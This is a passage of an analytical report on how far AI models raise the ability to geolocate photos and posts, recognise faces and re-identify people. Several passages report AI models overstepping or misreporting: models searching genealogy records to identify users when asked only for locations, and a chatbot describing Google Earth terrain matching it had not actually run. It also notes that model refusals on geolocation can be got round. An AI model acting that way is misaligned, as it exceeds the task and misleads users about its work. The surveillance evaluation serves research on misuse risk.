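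Of the 2025 studies, this one comes closest to measuring uplift, because its human participants had ordinary tools. It still doesn't measure uplift, because it compares a model with people rather than people with and without the model. It covers six cities and their surroundings in one American state, with a check on 50 Street View images from elsewhere in the country. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested geolocation in South Korea with KoreaGEO, a test set for which native speakers evaluated generated captions.

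Refusals complicate all these comparisons. Luo and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude models out of the comparison with non-experts because the models seldom gave an address. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to produce coordinates 61% of the time, mostly because it declined, and o3 failed 33% of the time. Yet o3 had the highest accuracy of all 25 models at naming the city and country. A low score can mean that a model lacks the ability or that its developer trained it to refuse, and in the second case a user who gets past the refusal can use the ability. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot monitor for such attempts.

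### Anthropic's test on 6,000 photos

The 2025 figures are out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for newer models on 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos. It removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest by continent. Each model saw one still image at a time, with no metadata, search or other tools.

| Model | Median distance error | Share within 1 km |
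|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, from China) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The gap between models depends on the measure used. In the last two rows, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have practically the same median error, but Kimi K3 places 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km. The best open-weight model's median error is ten times that of Mythos Preview, yet it places 70% as many photos within 1 km. The share within 1 km matters more to someone trying to find a person.

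To check whether the models had memorised these public photos, Anthropic repeated the test on photos from after the models' training data ended. It reports a similar distribution of results but gives no separate figures.

An independent test of other companies' models provides better support. For *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues queried Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in October and November 2026. On YFCC4k, a set of 4,536 photos from the same Flickr collection, Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% within 1 km and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The two tests selected their photos differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best models from the three developers scored in the same range. In 2023, Haas and colleagues set a record on YFCC4k with a purpose-built model that placed 10.4% within 1 km.

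Jiang and colleagues also report accuracy at shorter distances, which other studies usually leave out. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 7.5% of the photos within 100 metres, close enough for someone to search for the exact spot on foot, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 5.7%. Both models placed about 0.5% within 10 metres. This low rate is evidence against memorisation, because a retrieval system whose database contained some of the test photos placed 14% within 10 metres, and a model that had memorised the coordinates should have done similarly well.

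### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

Until recently, published rankings suggested that purpose-built geolocation systems were still ahead of general models. These systems learn from or search a reference collection of photos with known locations. Jiang and colleagues found that in four of the five benchmarks they audited, 56% to 98% of the test photos came from photographers who also had pictures in the reference collection. The rankings therefore partly rewarded systems for matching a photographer's camera and habits, or another picture from the same trip, which they could do without recognising the place.

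Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by deleting those photographers' pictures from the collection. Deleting pictures makes any such system worse, so they also built a control collection of the same size by deleting the test photos already in the original and then others at random. GeoRanker, the leading system on YFCC4k, placed 33% of photos within 1 km of their true locations with the original collection, 25% with the control collection, and 12% without the photographers' pictures. General models do not use the collection, so their scores stayed the same, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol moved up to first and second place. The rankings changed in the same way on a set of street views.

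This raises the estimate of uplift. For a photo by someone whose pictures are in no collection, Gemini 3.8 Flash is about twice as likely as GeoRanker to place it within 1 km, and it takes far less expertise to use. The old ranking implied that a person who could already run GeoRanker had nothing to gain from a chatbot. GeoRanker keeps its advantage for an agency that already holds a person's earlier photos with their locations, because recognising the photographer is then a good way to find the place.

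The general models' undisclosed training data may include many pictures by the same Flickr users. The check at 10 metres would detect a model that had memorised coordinates, but not one that had only learned a photographer's usual subjects and places.

### Whether the best models are superhuman

Anthropic concludes that frontier models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human results for its own 6,000 photos, so it used those from Haas and colleagues, who entered their model PIGEON in 458 GeoGuessr matches without telling the opponents. The median error in those matches was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Mythos Preview's 37 km is about a quarter of the Champion Division's error.

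But the players were looking at roads, while the models were looking at Flickr photos. Grainge and colleagues found roads much harder for models, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed this with newer ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of Flickr photos within 1 km but only 7.0% of street views. Of the 5,000 street views, 274 had GPS coordinates printed in the picture, which a model could simply read. If Gemini 3.8 Flash located all of those, it placed only 1.6% of the remaining street views within 1 km. People probably also find holiday photos easier than empty roads, in which case the champions would have come closer than 151 km on Anthropic's images.

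GeoGuessr also makes each round of a match harder than the last. Haas and colleagues say this is why PIGEON did worse in the matches than in their own test on 5,000 random locations, where its median error was 44 km.

Anthropic's comparison is also biased in the other direction, because players could look around and move through the scene while the models saw one frame. During PIGEON's development, switching from a single image to a four-image panorama cut its median error from 131 to 61 km. If people benefit to the same degree, a champion limited to one frame would have had a median error of around 300 km. The biases may roughly cancel, but nobody has measured them on the same photos, so a fourfold lead could be mostly real or mostly an artefact.

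In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with humans fairer by testing 23 models on the same scenes that finalists saw in 42 rounds of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup finals. The models could turn, zoom and move. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest among them, averaging 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. These averages correspond to errors of 207 and 70 km.

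The conditions differed here too. The finalists had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates from memory. Taking the better of two guesses raises the human score. Opus 4.8 also rose to 4,646 points when Mao and colleagues removed its ability to move, and its median score of 4,923 corresponds to an error of about 23 km, so a few bad rounds account for much of its deficit. Claude Fable 5 averaged 4,937 points on the rounds it answered, more than the experts, but it scored nothing on 18 of the 42 rounds, mostly because it ran out of steps before answering. The rounds it did answer may have been easier.

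On this evidence, the best models are close to world-class GeoGuessr players and may well be better on ordinary outdoor photos. "Approaching superhuman" is a fair description if "human" means a GeoGuessr player working quickly. It does not extend to a patient investigator with maps, satellite images and several hours to search. Trials by the investigative group Bellingcat are a better test of that comparison.

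For most questions about harm, it is more useful to compare Kimi K3 with less skilled people than with champions, because few stalkers could get a champion's help. The model's median error of 385 km is less than a quarter of the Gold Division's and about a tenth of that of the novices in the study by Jay and colleagues. The images differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. People with little ability to locate photos gain the most from the model.

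### Locating people from what they write

People can reveal their location in text even if they never post a photo. Anthropic tested this on GeoText, a public collection of geotagged Twitter posts from 2010. It defined each user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they posted most, and kept the 1,697 test-set users who had such a cluster. The models received one week of each user's posts, without names, and could use a restricted search tool.

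The median error in locating users from text was 20.1 km for Mythos Preview, 20.9 km for Mythos 5 and 21.7 km for Opus 5. Kimi K3 followed at 26.4 km, and Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, were at about 31 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. The models' medians were much closer together than on photos, where the worst was ten times the best. Many developers' models therefore seem to share this ability already, and restricting the few strongest would do less to contain it than it would for photos.

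An error of 20 km identifies a metropolitan area but not a home. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km. Anyone relying on a single model would presumably have found fewer. Anthropic sorted the 135 by how the models had found them:

| What led to the location | Users | Share of all 1,697 |
|---|---|---|
| Named places, such as a street, a venue or a student residence | 95 | 5.6% |
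| Indirect signs, such as dialect, local events or sports teams | 17 | 1.0% |
| Mostly luck, such as guessing a city centre near the user's home | 23 | 1.4% |

Most of the successes thus involved people who had more or less stated where they were. A human reader with time to read everything could have found many of them, so in these cases the model mainly saves labour. The model located about one user in a hundred through inference that an ordinary reader might not manage.

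GeoText has been online since 2010, so Anthropic checked whether the models had memorised it by giving them only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asking where they lived. None could place them, and all did about as badly as the New York guess or worse. During the main test, a monitor also blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post. These precautions are sensible, but a model that recalls nothing from a pseudonym might still recognise a post from its training data and recall the location attached to it. Testing on recent posts, as Anthropic did with recent photos, would have ruled this out.

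Anthropic had asked only for locations, but the transcripts show that the models regularly tried to identify the users, which the scores do not measure. When one user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both searched for the surname or for genealogical records. The searches led them to the area where the family lived, but their answers were still 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Although the attempt to find the person failed, it shows a model moving from "fix" to "find" without being told to, because identifying someone is a natural way to locate them. A safeguard that checks only for requests to identify people would miss this behavior.

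Anthropic suspects that the models would have done better with fewer restrictions, and says it wants to be careful about whether and how to test this. The posts were also written sixteen years before the results. People now write on different platforms and in different ways, and the benchmark cannot show whether they reveal more or less than they did then.

### Knowing a place and finding a way around it

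The other tasks in *GeoGuesser Bench* show that machine vision has not improved across the board, despite high scores on photos. Besides asking for coordinates, Mao and colleagues asked models to name the street, city, state or country around them, and to find, read or count objects that were out of view at the start. The best models correctly named 62.5% of places but correctly answered only 35.0% of the questions about objects.

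The same models did not lead on every task. GPT-5.4 came third out of 23 on one set of coordinate questions but tied for 18th at finding objects. Across all the models, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.39, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.69, so the two abilities may be moderately related, but they are clearly not closely related.

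The failures show the same split. Mao and colleagues examined 865 failed attempts by four models. Errors in planning a route or keeping track of the surroundings appeared in 60% to 80% of them, depending on the task, while misreading the image appeared in 14% to 35%. One model, asked to count the lanterns along a street, miscounted those overhead and left out those it had already passed. None of the four was among the strongest models in the study, and some of the failures came from the 40-step limit, which cut off 28.5% of the attempts to find objects. A user who let a model run longer would probably get better results.

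Locating a scene takes far less exploration than counting the lanterns. When Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 points without moving, it typically looked at less than a third of the scene around it and never tilted the camera. Road markings, vegetation and a sign or two were often enough, because the hard part is knowing what these look like in thousands of places, which the model learned in training. Counting the lanterns takes almost no knowledge of the world, but the model has to remember where it has been and what it has already seen.

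Benchmarks on photos and text test "fix" only for people who leave material online. Following someone through a street takes skills closer to those the same models perform poorly on. Anthropic notes a similar limit to its own results. Its tests mostly resemble searching for people in large cities, and it leaves pinpointing something in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield for future research.

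## Tests by investigators on real geolocation work

Benchmarks score a guess against known coordinates, but an OSINT investigator doesn't know the location in advance and must show from other evidence that a guess is right. Investigators and fact-checkers have run their own tests of AI models. These tests are much smaller than the academic benchmarks, but they use photos that are new to the models, and the testers know how much precision the work requires.

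### From a plausible area to a verified spot

Investigators start with a guess about the region and narrow it down. Casapu, a GeoGuessr world champion, told Georgia Tech that roads and electricity poles help identify the country, and that vegetation and architecture then narrow the location further. A GeoGuessr player can click on the map at that point, but an investigator goes on to compare the photo with satellite or street-level pictures of each candidate place. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), describe matching landmarks, road layouts and terrain by eye, which often takes a long time. The location counts as verified when all the fixed features in the photo match one spot and nothing contradicts it.

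A photo that Bellingcat used in 2025 shows a hotel on the Dutch coast with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many AI models placed it in Scheveningen, a seaside town with a Ferris wheel. But Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, and the photo was from Noordwijk, another town on the same coast. The models chose a plausible place based on the most striking clue without checking whether the other details ruled it out. Bellingcat's *Online Masterclass in Visual Intelligence* therefore teaches investigators to build and test hypotheses instead of relying on intuition.

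### Bellingcat's two rounds in 2025

In June 2025, Bellingcat asked 20 language models to locate 25 of its staff's own holiday photos, for 500 tests in all. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside. Bellingcat compared the models with Google Lens, a free reverse image search tool. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and a few ChatGPT models beat Lens, but "not by much", according to *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a blog post on the results. The other models did worse than Lens. Press reports that April had called ChatGPT's ability to locate photos "scary". The post attributes the difference in tone largely to Bellingcat's comparison with an existing tool.

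Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 24 models, dropping five photos that it had published in the meantime. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article, reports that Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to name Noordwijk. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did worse than the older o4-mini-high. In one city scene, o4-mini-high had identified the exact street, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. OpenAI had by then withdrawn o4-mini-high, so its customers temporarily lost some of this ability. A developer or regulator that tracks geolocation therefore has to test each release, because a newer model may be worse at it.

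Answers in the August round earned 0 to 10 points, and naming the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark earned the full 10. The scale measured how well models narrowed the search, and models got no extra credit for finding the spot where the photographer stood.

### Fifty-two unpublished photos

In Bellingcat's third round of tests, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) set out to check Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching superhuman ability. They tested versions of Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral, the open-weight model Kimi, a commercial geolocation service called GeoSeer, and GeoClip, a geolocation model that does not generate text. Each was given 52 photos that had never appeared online, including harder scenes than in earlier rounds, and had to give a single set of coordinates for each photo.

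Postma and Ramalho reported the GeoGuessr score and added a "Mean Log Score", which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal credit for every tenfold reduction in distance error. An improvement from 5 km to 500 metres, which barely changes the GeoGuessr score, counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km. This suits investigators, who often know the city from a caption or a witness and need help with the last few kilometres.

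Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, and several placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho conclude that the models have improved a lot but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres, more than Greater London, so an investigator can still have most of the comparison work left to do after a model places a photo within that distance.

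Few of the failures were refusals. GeoSeer declined four photos and a Mistral model declined one, while Kimi gave no coordinates for one photo and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another. The scores therefore reflect ability more directly than those in the 2025 studies where refusals were common. They may still understate what a determined user could achieve. In preliminary tests, tools that Bellingcat is developing for AI agents further improved the results of general models.

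Using unpublished photos prevents a model from recalling a picture or its coordinates from its training data, and prevents a search tool from finding the same file with a caption. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on images absent from public datasets, and they note that researchers seldom take this precaution. The precaution is hard to take with photos found online, even when a search finds no match. In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026) describes a test by the training company OSINT Combine in which Google Lens found no exact match for a photo of Donetsk and suggested that it might be unique, but Yandex found the same file on multiple websites. Testers who use their own unposted pictures avoid this problem, though the models may still have seen many other pictures of the same places.

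A model that placed exactly 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km succeeded 19% of the time, but with so few photos, its true rate on similar pictures could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. The best general models in the large Flickr tests placed about 24% within 1 km, which falls inside that range. Bellingcat's result therefore gives no sign that memorised photos inflated the benchmark scores by much, but a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. The sample is also too small to separate models with similar scores, since even a difference between 10 and 15 photos placed within 1 km could be chance. Because Bellingcat deliberately chose harder scenes, its percentages don't estimate how often a model would locate an ordinary person's photo.

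### Ten photos from The Paper

The Paper ran a similar test in November 2026 with six tools that an ordinary reader could use. It removed the coordinates from ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. Four of the tools were chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek. The other two were GeoSeer and Geo-Sleuth, an open-source geolocation program that ran on an OpenAI model in this test.

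ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km. Each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. The medians for Gemini and DeepSeek were 259 km and 420 km, although each placed five of the ten photos within 25 km. The medians exaggerate the difference between the tools because, with ten photos, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest errors. DeepSeek's fifth best guess was within 25 km, so its sixth must have missed by more than 800 km. If it had placed one more photo within 25 km, its median would have been less than 25 km. According to the paper, ten photos and a single run are only a rough guide.

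The ranking also depends on the measure. GeoSeer and Doubao placed fewer photos precisely than ChatGPT, but they came first and second on total GeoGuessr points because they made fewer enormous errors. GeoSeer's developer advertises that it places 67% of photos in a public test set within 1 km. On The Paper's photos, it placed far fewer within 1 km than within 25 km. The Paper tested only ten photos, too few to refute the company's figure, and used the free, fast version. Still, the gap is a reason to prefer tests on pictures a vendor has never seen.

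Before the test, the fact-checkers ranked the photos by how hard they expected each to be. They expected a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles to be the easiest because it showed a landmark and a bus stop sign. Gemini placed it in Japan, and the photo came only seventh in the tools' combined score. All six tools placed a Spanish scene of medium expected difficulty within 1 km. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model has located a photo correctly just because the photo looks easy.

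### Whether a model can do the checking

If models could check their own guesses, a person would not need to do the last step. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested a version of this ability in *GeoContext*. They showed five models street-level photos, each with a claimed location, and asked whether the photographer had been within 150 metres of it. They scored 6,270 answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a judge separates true claims from false ones regardless of any general tendency to answer yes or no. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell them apart, and at a d′ of 1, a judge with no such tendency would be right about 69% of the time when half the claims are true. None of the models reached 1. When they accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of cases, so a user could not have filtered out the errors by keeping only confident answers.

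The models in this experiment had only the photo and the claim. An investigator would also open satellite and street images of the claimed place, and a model that could do the same might perform much better. But the user has to check that the model actually opened them. The Paper found that chatbots described using map tools that they did not necessarily have full access to. ChatGPT later admitted that it had not run the three-dimensional terrain matching it had described doing in Google Earth.

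Searching the web can also reinforce a model's mistake. The Paper's fact-checkers observe that a search based on a wrong candidate tends to find more material that supports it. CJR's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports a similar pattern in an experiment that asked models to identify a photo's location, date and photographer. Models that got the location wrong often then got the date and photographer wrong too. An investigator who asks the same model to check its answer may therefore get the same wrong answer with more arguments for it.

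Software can automate more of the comparison where suitable reference pictures exist. Geo-Sleuth compares a photo with satellite and street images before a language model examines the leading candidates, but on The Paper's ten photos it was no more precise than ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reports on a police tool that matches an interior photo to a specific property listing. The need for a human at the last step thus depends partly on which places have pictures on file, and it may shrink as more places are added.

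### How much time narrowing saves

In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared AI to an electric whisk and described the work as "just the same job done quicker", with a result that someone still has to check. The time saved depends on which part of the job was slow and how often the model is wrong. In a hypothetical example, an investigator needs two hours to establish a location by hand. A model suggests an area in five minutes, and the investigator then spends the usual time trying to confirm it. If the suggestion is wrong, the investigator starts again by hand.

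| Work by hand | Time without AI | Time if the model is right | Time if it is wrong | Average if it is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes narrowing, 30 confirming | 120 | 35 | 155 | 95 |
| 30 minutes narrowing, 90 confirming | 120 | 95 | 215 | 155 |

The model saves 25 minutes on average in the first case but adds 35 in the second, because the investigator spends so long on bad leads. Someone who can dismiss a bad lead at a glance would lose far less time, so experienced investigators may benefit more than beginners from a model that is often wrong. But beginners have more to gain from a correct suggestion, since they might never have found the right country alone.

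The two-hour job is for a user who insists on certainty. Postma and Ramalho stress that a wrong location can get people killed in a military setting and ruin an investigative group's reputation. But a stalker may be content to try three streets in turn, and a repressive police force may not mind questioning the wrong household. A plausible area can be enough for them to act on, and the model's errors then harm whoever is at the wrong address. The finding that trustworthy geolocation still requires humans is well supported, but this requirement limits careful users more than reckless ones.

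### A trial that would measure uplift

All of these tests gave photos to models. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give the same photos to people, some with AI and some without, and record how long they took and how often they were right. No such trial of geolocation seems to have been published. The nearest substitutes are human baselines, such as the results of the eight volunteers Jay and colleagues tested without AI. But a person using a model might do better than either would alone, or might do worse after trusting a confident mistake.

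A trial would need at least three randomly assigned groups. One would use maps, satellite images and conventional search, another would also have an open-weight model, and the last would have the strongest commercial model. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much a developer could prevent by restricting its best model while the open-weight one remained available. Researchers should also run the models alone on the same photos to see what the human adds. They should report results for beginners and experienced investigators separately, because an average would not describe either group accurately.

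The group without AI is harder to set up than it used to be. Hunter notes that image search tools now tend to identify or describe a scene before they look for copies of the picture, and Google Lens offers AI Mode alongside its exact matches. The researchers would have to either block such features to measure the total effect of AI, or allow them and measure only what a chatbot adds to the tools people already have.

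The test should use unpublished photos from volunteers, including the types that matter for harm, such as residential streets. Each participant would get a fixed time per photo, perhaps an hour, and would submit either coordinates with a stated confidence or a report that the location could not be confirmed. The main result would be the share of photos located to within about 50 metres. The researchers would also count confident wrong answers, which matter most to bystanders. When measuring speed, they should treat an unsolved photo as having taken longer than the time limit, because averaging only the solved photos would make a tool that solved only easy ones look fast.

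Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If ordinary tools succeeded on 20% of photos and AI raised this to 30%, researchers would need about 290 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because a participant who does well on one photo tends to do well on others. If each person tried ten photos, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between their attempts, each group would need about 56 people, or 560 attempts.

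The result would supply a missing number in the product model of an attack, the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of completing the "fix" step. That factor would be 1.5 if experts went from 20% to 30%, and ten if beginners went from 2% to 20%, even though beginners with AI would still do worse than experts with AI.

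## Experiments on recognising and linking people

Working out where a photo was taken helps with the "fix" step of the kill chain. Someone who wants to harm or monitor a person may also need to learn who they are (part of "find") or follow them from one camera to the next (part of "track"). Face recognition compares facial features, and it leads to a name if the matching photo has one attached. Person re-identification relies mostly on clothing, build and belongings, so it can follow a stranger across a city without naming them. Account linking connects online profiles that belong to the same person. It works largely from text, but can supply a name or a daily routine that no camera recorded.

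### How systems compare people

Like a re-identification system, a face recognition system turns each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that developers train the neural network on pairs of photos. Training makes the two lists more alike when the photos show the same person and less alike when they show different people. The network can then compare people who were not in its training data. The image-search models that Nguyen and colleagues tested describe each image with 512 numbers, and a search compares two images by treating their lists as arrows in 512-dimensional space and measuring the angle between them.

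A face recognition system gives each comparison a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

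Researchers summarise the results with several measures. The examples in this table are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 accuracy | Share of searches in which the top result is the right person | 80 of 100 searches: 80% |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | How close to the top a search places all images of the right person, averaged over many searches | A person's two images come 1st and 4th: the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 75%, for that search |
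| False match rate | Share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts | 3 of 100,000 comparisons: 0.003% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (share of reported links that are real) and recall (share of real links reported) | Precision 75%, recall 60%: F1 of 67% |

Tests that report rank-1 accuracy and mAP normally include the right person in the collection. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, describes "open-world" matching, in which the person may be absent, as harder. Matching people seen by a street camera is almost always open-world, because most passers-by are not on any list.

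The false match rate can also be misleading, because it describes a single comparison and a search makes many. At a rate of one in a million, a search through 12 million photos would produce about 12 false matches if the comparisons were independent. Large searches therefore need a much stricter threshold than unlocking a phone. For searches, NIST reports how often a photo of someone who is not in the collection produces any match.

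### Face recognition in good and bad conditions

NIST runs the main independent tests of face recognition, using photos that are not public. In 2019, it reported that, with good portraits, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches through 12 million people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates for mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, the best algorithm missed about one true match in 2,000 when searching 1.6 million mugshots, with a threshold that allowed a false match in about one search in 300.

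The French company IDEMIA leads several of the latest rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including one through 12 million identities. It also reported that its new entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches that compare visa and border photos. NIST ran the tests, although vendors tend to publicise their best results.

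Grother illustrates the progress with his own face. He added his 2004 portrait to a collection of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches succeeded with photos that included a full profile view and a picture from 2021, though a few other photos gave weak matches or none. Ten algorithms tested on one man's photos can't show how often such searches succeed in general. Grother also lists the conditions under which a search should always succeed. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, and the database must contain a photo of the person that is not too old. The search photo must be unmanipulated and within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and so on. He still makes exceptions for cases such as twins.

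Surveillance photos are often taken outside the conditions in which face recognition works well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an algorithm that misses about one mugshot in 500 misses about one in 30 when it compares visa photos with pictures from a kiosk. Error rates are probably higher for street footage, where people, unlike those at a kiosk, often aren't standing in front of the camera. Those rates are hard to measure because researchers have no large collections of street images with known identities.

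Age also affects accuracy. In one NIST test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, the stored photos showed people in their early teens and the search photos were ten years newer. The algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

A bad photo can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that a face reduced to 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high similarity score with a different person's face. A search with a blurry photo may therefore return the wrong person with a high score, which is more dangerous for bystanders than returning no match.

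False matches are also much more common for some groups than for others. The top algorithm in March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that estimates for such narrow groups are noisy and that mislabelled photos may inflate them. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that rates for racial groups differ in practice by a factor of about 1.5. For the ten best algorithms in NIST's tests, the rates for West Africans and Eastern Europeans differed by an average factor of 23.

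### Re-identification that nobody built

An organisation may be able to follow people without buying a system designed to do so, because image-search models trained only on objects and animals can still pick out individual people. Nguyen and colleagues call this "overlearning", meaning that a network gains abilities beyond its training objective.

The researchers built two training sets of about 93,000 images each from YouTube-VIS, a public collection of labelled videos. One set included 1,792 people and the other had none. They trained four types of model on each set, then used images of people from other videos as search queries. They gave the models perfect outlines of each person, so the test measured only how well the models matched images.

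The models trained on images without people reached between 80.0% and 87.2% mAP. Adding people to the training set raised the scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. However, these models had already been trained on large general image collections, which probably contained many people. The best evidence for overlearning is therefore a version of CLIP trained from scratch on only the set without people, which still reached 78.4%.

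The headline figure of 87.2% comes from an easy test, because YouTube-VIS labels follow a person within one short video, where clothes and lighting barely change. On two standard benchmarks with low-resolution images typical of surveillance cameras, the models trained without people scored only 22% to 35%, and the version of CLIP trained from scratch scored below 20%. On one of those benchmarks, the CLIP trained from scratch did worse than an off-the-shelf CLIP with no further training, so earlier exposure to pictures of people may explain part of the ability there.

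Nguyen and colleagues tried two safeguards. "Index exclusion" uses a detector to recognise people and leaves them out of the searchable database. "Confusion loss" changes the training so that images of the same person get dissimilar lists of numbers. The table gives the results for CLIP on YouTube-VIS.

| Safeguard | mAP for people | mAP for other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% |
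| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% |

Index exclusion reduces useful performance by almost nothing, but it fails for anyone the detector doesn't recognise as a person. If the detector misses people from some groups more often, more members of those groups remain searchable. Confusion loss reduces performance more, and it requires training images of people, which a developer may have left out to protect privacy. On a second video collection, the two safeguards together lowered the score for other objects from 63.5% to 51.5%. The researchers also found ways around confusion loss that raised mAP for people on a surveillance benchmark from 0.6% to as much as 6.1%.

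These safeguards only help an operator who wants to avoid tracking people, since one who wants to track them can leave the safeguards out. A tool sold for finding stolen cars may also be able to follow a pedestrian, even though nobody designed or tested it for that. Developers and regulators would therefore have to test what a model can do instead of relying on its stated purpose. Nguyen and colleagues think such tools may also fall outside European legal definitions of biometric identification.

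### Changed clothes, long distances and views from the air

Much of the success of re-identification comes from clothing, and a system that depends on clothing will lose track of people who change it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one surveillance benchmark, CLIP scored 33.8% with images of whole people and 25.6% with images of only their upper clothing.

*VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that combined changes of clothes with distance and aerial views. The videos show 371 people on seven university campuses in four countries. Drones filmed them in two sessions, from heights of 5.8 to 120 metres, and each person changed outfits between sessions. Ten teams tried to match the drone videos with one another and with videos taken on the ground.

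When the winning team's system searched ground videos for a person seen from a drone, its top result was correct in 37.8% of searches and its mean average precision (mAP) was 43.9%. When both videos came from drones, the figures were 25.4% and 20.1%. A machine that acted on the top result would therefore have picked the wrong person most of the time. But at least one of the first ten results was correct in 75.3% of the drone-to-ground searches, so a human analyst could have used the system to make a shortlist.

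Height caused the largest drop in performance. Across teams, the average mAP for matching drone video to ground video fell from 33.2% at low altitude to 17.7% at the greatest heights, where a person fills only a few pixels. Filming from directly overhead instead of at an angle lowered mAP by about three percentage points. Because the main problem is the number of pixels, a longer lens should recover some of the loss, so these results are a poor guide to what an army with better sensors could do.

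The competition does not show how much of the difficulty came from the clothes. Methods designed for changed clothes use other cues, such as body shape. According to *SAS-VPReID* (2026), a paper on far-distance re-identification, these methods often need sharp images and may fail at long range, when blur and low resolution hide those cues.

Even the best of these scores come from a small, closed-world test. NIST's largest face searches cover more than 30,000 times as many people as appear in the drone videos. On current public evidence, a machine can identify a face in a good photo far more reliably than it can recognise a distant figure in new clothes. This weakness matters less if a drone keeps its target in sight, because re-identification is needed only when tracking fails.

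### A million passers-by

In an invented example, cameras scan a million passers-by, 100 of whom are on a watchlist. The system recognises 95% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct. Most alerts are false because the 0.1% error rate applies to the 999,900 people who are not on the list.

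| False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

A perfect hit rate would add only five true alerts, while a tenfold reduction in the false-alert rate would remove 900 false ones. The false-alert rate also depends on who is scanned. Grother presents results for one algorithm whose threshold nominally allowed a false match in one search in 500. The actual rate was about one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

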